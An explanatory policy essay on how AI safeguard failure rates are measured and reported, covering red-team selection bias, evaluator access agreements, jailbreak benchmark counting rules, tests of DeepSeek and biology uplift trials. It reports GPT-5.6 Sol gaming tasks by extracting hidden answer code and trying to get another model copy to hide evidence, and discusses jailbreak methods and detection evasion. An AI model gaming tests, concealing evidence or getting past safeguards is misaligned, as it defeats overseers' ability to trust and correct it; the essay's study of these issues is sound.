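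These proposals would help the public learn that a flaw exists, but they would not show how common successful attacks are, because flaw reports do not include failed attempts. They could even make the published success rate more misleading. If safe harbours raised the chance that a successful attack is published from 40% to 80% in the example above, and nothing else changed, the published success rate would rise from 30% to 46%. A legislator could wrongly conclude from this rise that the products had become worse.

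### Which behaviours, and for how long

Developers also influence what outside testers look for. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors in September 2026. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study or evaluate AI systems. Staff from these organisations will work inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors".

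The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists four evaluators' assignments at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will review the company's internal tests for deception and similar faults. These are serious questions, but clean reports from all four would still not answer GAO's question about what a customer with bad intentions can extract from a chatbot.

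Assessors have some freedom within these limits. For example, METR can set its own priorities for the training run. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

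Stopping a test at the first success exaggerates the attack success rate, and a short test may miss a flaw that takes longer to find. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo has four months.

Testers can also change a result after the test has ended, by deciding which runs to count. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete long software tasks. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's measure was the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time:

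| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

This test measured ability rather than safeguards, but a red team faces the same choice when an attack partly works or a tool breaks. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. If it had published only one, readers could not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

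### Does each side publish what suits it?

Developers benefit when tests find no successful attacks, since they want to sell their models and avoid new rules. Successful attacks benefit critics who want those rules, security companies that sell protection, and journalists who need a story. The record is mixed on whether each side hides results that are inconvenient for it.

Developers do disclose embarrassing failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o described the model imitating a user's voice. Anthropic reported four universal jailbreaks of one version of its classifiers. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR then published a cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol that was higher than for any other public model it had tested in the same way, even though OpenAI had to approve the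 post.

The bias is easier to see in emphasis and timing. The GPT-4o system card presented the voice problem alongside a remedy, a classifier that caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices in internal tests. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that outside experts had beaten a version that withstood its bounty programme. None of the nine safety disclosures Kaur reviewed reported how strongly results were correlated. Developers therefore seem more willing to disclose a failure they have dealt with than to publish details that would weaken a reassuring number.

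Disclosure also varies by company. Mowshowitz concludes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card lacks many things that Anthropic's cards contain. If legislators rank companies by the number of failures each reports, they will punish the companies that disclose the most.

METR found OpenAI's disclosures reassuring, because a company that catches and reports fairly obvious misbehaviour would probably catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Fewer reported failures can therefore mean a safer model, a model that hides its behaviour better or a company that discloses less.

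Critics and security companies also report some failed attacks. FAR.AI's leaderboard included two models that withstood its attacks, and GAO disclosed that its prewritten prompts had failed on every platform. Cisco's "up to 88%", however, is the top of a range, so a reader who remembers only that number will overestimate the typical rate.

### Who controls an outside report

Contracts can keep a finding out of public view even when the tester wants to publish it. METR did its June evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reported that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's 2026 biological-risk bounty was stricter. It offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and put all findings under a non-disclosure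 agreement, according to an unsigned newsletter, Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). Under such terms, the public learns how many people tried and how many succeeded only if the company publishes the figures.

The agreements of autumn 2026 give testers more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It said the evaluators would share evidence and conclusions that the company could not fully publish itself, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise.

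The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with the terms that Transluce and Apollo have described at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Redactions | In METR's October assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
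| Delays | METR published its October assessment on 5 November. | OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and can ask assessors to delay publication. |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. | Both groups can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. |

Press coverage of the Anthropic agreement shows how much a reader's impression depends on which of its terms a reporter picks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers in the headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also led with the access, but added that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

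METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Although it was not about jailbreaks, it is a good test of publication rights. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement about material they could not see.

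In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and because there was no veto, it could still say so publicly.

OpenAI's ban on results about internal models would cover good and bad results alike, so it would leave a gap in the public's knowledge without biasing the results for released models. A delay is more likely to bias the record if its purpose is to give the company time to fix a problem, which is one of the principles Constantin reports. Clean results need no fix, so they can come out at once while successful attacks wait. The delay may protect users, but a legislature that votes during it will see a record that makes the models look safer than the full results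 would.

The restriction on Apollo's interviews could also favor reassuring findings. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, and OpenAI has more reason to confirm a reassuring statement than a damaging one. Apollo can report a refusal, which at least lets readers know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

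### What reaches a legislator

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted METR report. The company refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

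In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that keeping information from competitors is a reason not to publish it, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private. The argument is strong if the committee can keep a secret, because a confidential copy would then meet Anthropic's stated concern. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. This gives the full evidence to someone outside management, but not to a legislature or regulator.

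Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to relying on private judgement. Companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, outsiders need to see and argue over the evidence before anyone can write good standards. A confidential copy would help Byrne's committee judge one report, but other researchers couldn't use it to improve the methods behind that report.

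### Recording every attempt

One public exercise reported nearly all of its attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges, which ranged from getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number to making it get a sum wrong. *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' account, covers more than 17,000 conversations, of which graders accepted about 2,700, or roughly 15%, as successes.

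If the organisers had kept only the successful attacks, they would have had about 2,700 alarming transcripts and no record of the nearly 15,000 other conversations. Because the platform recorded every conversation, nobody had to guess how much more likely a success was to be reported than a failure.

The 15% is not a base rate for real attacks, because the organisers chose the challenges, the developers agreed to take part, and the participants were volunteers with less than an hour each. Participants also decided which conversations to submit for grading, so an abandoned conversation counted as unsuccessful even if the model had misbehaved. The figure also counts arithmetic errors and leaked secrets together. A complete record corrects for selective publication, but not for the choices that testers made earlier.

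Testers who must withhold dangerous transcripts can still publish how many campaigns they ran, including abandoned ones, and the target, length and outcome of each. This information alone is enough to prevent the distortion in the 46% example.

### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had received the results of all 74 trials studied. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in a journal. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency had judged 51% positive.

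Registration seems to reduce selective reporting. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart treatments funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in a public register, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but we would expect a drop if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data.

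A red team could register the product, the behaviour, the number of campaigns, the time limit and the rule for counting a success. It couldn't register its prompts, because good testers improvise, as GAO's investigators did. It would also have to keep the entry secret from the developer until the test ended, or the developer could prepare for it. Depositing a cryptographic hash of the plan would keep it secret, provided that the team had to reveal the plan later. Otherwise the team could deposit many plans and reveal only the successful ones.

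Registration is of little use without a duty to report results. The antidepressant trials misled doctors even though the regulator knew about every one. A team could also run unregistered tests first and register only the attacks it expected to work. Policymakers could discourage this by giving unregistered tests less weight when estimating success rates. They should still consider these tests, because a confirmed success proves that an attack can work, however the tester found it.

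### Choosing targets at random

Even with a register, testers can pick the products and behaviours most likely to produce the result they want. Choosing both at random prevents this. GAO randomly assigned platforms to scenarios, but it did not choose the platforms or the scenarios at random.

A regulator could list 300 behaviours that a product is supposed to refuse, draw 30 at random, and run one attack campaign of fixed length for each. If 6 of the 30 succeeded, the estimated rate for the whole list would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. This estimate is imprecise, but neither the company nor its critics would have chosen the cases. The regulator could then compare the result with published tests of the same behaviours to estimate roughly how selective the published record is.

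Random draws put some testing effort into minor behaviours that experts would skip. A regulator could reduce that effort by drawing more heavily from dangerous behaviours and adjusting the average afterwards. Consent is the harder problem, because if testing stays voluntary, a company could withdraw if its product were drawn, and the sample would no longer be random.

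## When can the failure rates of two AI systems be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are as unsound as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. That comparison would show little about which drug is better, no matter how many patients took part.

On one account, the measured success rate of attacks estimates an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attack goals, the conditions of the attack (such as the system's settings and the number of tries) and the definition of success. If two tests differ in any of these, their rates may estimate different things. Even if the tests match on all three, each must measure its probability accurately for the rates to be comparable.

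### One response or the best of 392

One study compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The new method scored 89% and the older one 31%. For the older method, the researchers collected one response to each harmful request. For the new one, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and counted a success if the judge accepted the most harmful-looking one. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would score 1% under the first rule and 98% under the second. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

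Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original comparison had reported success rates of 31% for the same unaltered requests with one response each, 88% for its best jailbreak and less than 60% for most others. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable either. Still, a jailbreak given 50 tries should at least have to outperform the unaltered request given the same number.

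The counting rule can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose System A gives a harmful answer to any given request 2% of the time, while System B always gives a harmful answer to 5 out of 100 requests and never to the other 95.

| Counting rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One response per request | 2% | 5% |
| Best of 50 responses per request | 64% | 5% |

System A is safer if each person asks once, but System B is safer if attackers can keep trying, and a single failure rate doesn't show this difference.

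*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that the ranking of two attacks on the same model reversed between two comparisons. The first attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could use up to five. The researchers also changed the first attack's search method between the comparisons, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

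Sometimes two reports use the same term for different counting rules. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak is universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. In Anthropic's bounty programme, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight questions. A jailbreak that got seven answers would be universal only under the first rule, so a model with "no universal jailbreaks" in Anthropic's count could have one in the leaderboard's. The count also depends on the effort put into the search. On the two models that proved vulnerable, searches guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches.

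### Requests that break no policy

Many of the 160 requests in the jailbreak comparison did not break AI companies' usage policies, although they were supposed to. In the adult content category, for example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had nevertheless concluded that attacks got around OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time.

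Harmless requests distort a comparison by penalising systems that answer them. If half the requests in a test are harmless and every answer counts as a failure, a system that refuses only the harmful half has a 50% failure rate and ranks below one that refuses everything.

### How a judge's mistakes change the ranking

A judge can count a response as a success in two ways. It can correctly recognise a real success, or it can mistake a failed attack for a success. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Real successes make up a share *a* of all responses and failed attacks make up 1 − *a*, so:

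expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
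| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = **0.46** | 0.45 + 0.15 = **0.60** |

The judge misses more real successes for System A and raises more false alarms for System B. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate on both systems" would not show this difference. Researchers found a similar problem in practice when their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a harmful answer, an error the judges rarely made with other models.

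If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, their order stays correct on average, but the measured difference between their failure rates shrinks to the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Ratios are distorted even more. The word-matching judge in *Agentic Security*, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, would measure true rates of 1% and 10% as about 31% and 36%, reducing a tenfold ratio to about 1.2.

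Testers can correct for these errors if they know the error rates for each system:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. To estimate the judge's error rates, someone has to check a sample of responses from each system by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method, and note that studies rarely do.

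The choice of judge, the method used to decide whether an attack succeeded, can affect the measured failure rate more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a word-matching judge counted one attack as successful in 96.0% of 150 cases, the highest rate of eight attacks. An AI judge that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were counted it as successful in 2.7%, the lowest rate of the eight. The attack relied on translation, and a review of 50 answers from one model found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

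The ranking of the three models held up much better. Averaging the results over all eight attacks gives these success rates:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| AI judge with written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. But attacks on Vicuna succeeded about twice as often as attacks on Llama 2 according to the first two judges, and almost five times as often according to the third. In this case a policymaker could trust the ranking more than any estimate of how many times safer one model is than the other.

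### Comparing each system with itself

Another approach is to measure how much an attack changes a system's behaviour. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this increase of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

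A small gap between a system's failure rates with and without an attack doesn't make the system safe. A system that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time in both cases has no gap, but it is more dangerous than one whose rate rises from 1% to 6% under attack. Three large models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, a failure to understand the altered requests, and refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak rather than its content. The AI judges' tendency to label safe answers as unsafe may also have contributed.

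An earlier version of the benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, then changed how it chose the systems, requests and attacks, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that AI models have become safer.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek

Such comparisons became politically important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American models and reportedly cost much less to train. On 31 January, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported jailbreaking R1 with a 100% success rate.

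The researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set that includes topics such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request, and the researchers calculated the share of requests for which it found one. They set the temperature to zero and had people help verify the results. The assessment cost less than $50.

The researchers used 50 harmful requests, not "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts" as Fortune (2025) reported. Cisco's post doesn't state how many jailbreaks the program could try on each request, so the 100% doesn't mean that every attempt worked.

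Cisco compared six models, which SecurityWeek lists as R1, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism reports the score for Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports those for o1 and Claude. The intervals account for random variation in which 50 requests were drawn.

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
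|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| OpenAI o1 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

R1 and Llama differed by only two requests, which is too few to rank them. Both were clearly easier to jailbreak than Claude or o1. Llama is American, so the results don't divide neatly by country. Commenters on Cisco's post also pointed out that GPT-4o had not done much better.

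Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety. The test can't establish this, because the models differed in many other ways. Llama also did almost as badly, although Meta had far more money to spend. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. Its post recommended third-party guardrails to businesses and mentioned its own product, AI Defense.

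### The US government's test of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, which led to the September 2025 evaluation that produced the figures of 94% and 8%. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 94% was for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

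Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal security codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for American models. Ticong also reports that public jailbreaks worked in 95% to 100% of tests on DeepSeek and 5% to 12% on American models. The 94% figure is just below the DeepSeek range, so the two sets of figures probably use different counting rules.

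The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for the judge's errors to explain. A measured rate differs from the true rate by at most the share of responses the judge gets wrong. If the true rates were equal, the judge's error rates on the two groups would have to add up to at least 86%, an average of 43% each, which is little better than a coin toss. But an error rate of 2% on each model could produce the whole gap between R1 and Llama in Cisco's test.

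The cause of CAISI's gap is harder to identify. Ticong reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' online services. That was possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The result is useful to a company that wants to run DeepSeek on its own servers without added safeguards. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own app, which may have extra filters, and weaker still about Chinese AI in general.

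In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece". Hartford, who has a stake in the debate as a maker of AI models without safeguards, objected that CAISI used private tests that outsiders couldn't reproduce and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards, so CAISI might have measured the difference between open and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones.

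Cisco's 96% for Llama supports this argument. But Hartford was wrong that CAISI had not compared other open models, since its comparison included gpt-oss. Hartford called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no figures. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% for American models includes gpt-oss, the public jailbreaks that CAISI used rarely worked on it. Separate results for gpt-oss and the closed American models would show how much of the gap remains when only open-weight models are compared.

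"DeepSeek" is too broad a label for comparing failure rates. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against the related model V3.2-Speciale. A ranking of companies could therefore depend on which of the two models a tester picked.

### What officials did with the result

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that CAISI's evaluation showed "American AI dominates". CAISI's report was much more cautious. According to MeriTalk, the report said that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations".

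Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The hijacking results are relevant to an agency that might let a DeepSeek agent read its email. They are less relevant to a civil servant who opens the DeepSeek app on a work phone. The main worry there is that data goes to China, and CAISI's attack success rates provide no evidence about that.

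### Government comparisons in 2026

CAISI's more recent work deals with some of these problems. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May measured ability rather than resistance to attack, but it shows how the choice of tests affects a ranking. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

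In July, CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American and other Chinese models. It used 30 malicious requests about hacking, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the results for the jailbreak that worked best on that model. This is fairer than using the same jailbreak on every model, since a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to overall safety.

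Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks can inflate the measured success rate. If every jailbreak had a true success rate of 10% and the results were independent, the best of the 30 would still score about 22% on average, by luck, when each was tested on 30 requests. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of cases and measuring it on another. CAISI did so in its hijacking tests on public attacks, but its description of the hacking requests doesn't mention a separate set.

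CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including separate filters where the developer had installed them. It tested the Chinese models as downloaded weights, with no added filters. A buyer choosing between an American online service and a self-hosted Chinese model can use this comparison directly, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to know which country trains safer models, because the filters affect the American score.

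The ranking also depended on the type of misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Combining the two results into one safety score would require deciding how much each kind of failure matters.

Scores from different CAISI reports can't always be ranked together. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, NIST warned that the censorship scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had changed the questions.

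The renamed US centre's mandate now includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have begun building their own benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. A model could do well on one government's test and badly on the other's without either test being wrong, because the two governments would be counting different failures. Each government would have to run the other's test on the same model versions to find out whether they disagree about the models themselves.

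## Does a harmful answer in a test mean harm in the world?

A harmful answer from an AI system leads to harm only if someone who wants to hurt people tries the system, gets the answer, could not have gotten it as easily elsewhere, acts on it and succeeds. A red-team test measures only whether a determined user can get the answer.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's immediate outputs first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of its use second-order effects. It recommends red teaming to find failures and field testing to find out to what extent they occur in regular use. Researchers can field-test a homework assistant with ordinary users, but they can't recruit a representative sample of terrorists. For terrorist misuse, they have to estimate most of the steps between a harmful answer and real harm indirectly.

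### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose experts give a low and a high estimate for each link in the chain. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Link | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously want to carry out an attack in a given year | 20 | 200 |
| Share who try the AI system | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those who get a useful answer | 30% | 90% |
| Share of those who could not have got it as easily elsewhere | 10% | 50% |
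| Share of those who act on it | 5% | 25% |
| Share of those who succeed | 5% | 25% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.0003 successful attacks a year, or about one every 3,300 years. Multiplying the high estimates gives 4.5 a year, which is 15,000 times as many, although the low and high estimates for any single link differ by no more than a factor of ten.

The real uncertainty would be smaller, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. If each range is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the result runs from about one attack in 200 years to one in 3.6 years, a 56-fold range. A perfect red-team test that established exactly what share of would-be attackers get a useful answer would narrow the range only to 48-fold. Knowing exactly how many people want to carry out an attack would instead narrow it to 27-fold.

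A test that finds no harmful answers cannot show that safeguards stop everyone. If it could, it would matter much more, because harm requires every step to succeed, and blocking any one step for everyone would reduce the risk to zero.

### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Researchers measure how much a chatbot helps by randomly assigning similar people to work with or without AI, and giving both groups the same task, time and other resources. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the chatbot's help and 30% complete it with only a search engine, the chatbot has added nothing. It has added a great deal if only 2% succeed with the search engine alone.

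The choice of comparison also matters. Most trials compare people using AI and the internet with people using only the internet, which shows what AI adds in general. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new model may want to know what it adds to the models people can already use. Anthropic made this comparison with models already available when it judged the Fable 5 bypass to be minor.

Judging one bypass by what it adds to other available tools is fair, but it can hide the combined effect of several products. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmful task with the internet alone, and 30% can with any one of four chatbots. Withdrawing one chatbot would leave the success rate at 30%, so each developer could truthfully report that its product adds nothing to the others, even though the four together had tripled the rate.

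### Early biosecurity studies

Researchers have studied uplift most closely in biology, where the fear is that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information, and people often cited the exercise in policy debates. Critics pointed out that no comparison group had tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. The students also only gathered information and did not try to carry anything out.

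In a controlled study published in January 2024, the policy research organisation RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack in teams of three, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. But with about a dozen teams, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. Participants also used public chatbots that refused some requests, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

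In the same month, OpenAI reported a trial of 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology and half students. The trial used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, so the results are no longer useful evidence about current AI, but researchers still use comparison groups as these studies did.

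### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Newer trials have found large uplift in answering questions and planning experiments, but much less in laboratory work. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of virus-recovery protocols, for example, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of success of the internet group. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely" with AI, which is true only if success is rare without it. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

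Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

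Ten people without a technical background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI keeps differences in ability from affecting the comparison, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices. Another 47 people, who could program, did the two longest sets. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

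The largest test of AI help with laboratory work is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. This one randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much AI could help someone who had already got past that safeguard.

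The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

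This result is good evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, but poor evidence that AI made no difference. Because there were so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The AI group made more partial progress, leading at 21 of 22 stages, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. The researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. An accurate report of the trial could support either an advocate or a sceptic, depending on whether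 it quoted the 21 stages or the core tasks.

### Why the laboratory result was so low

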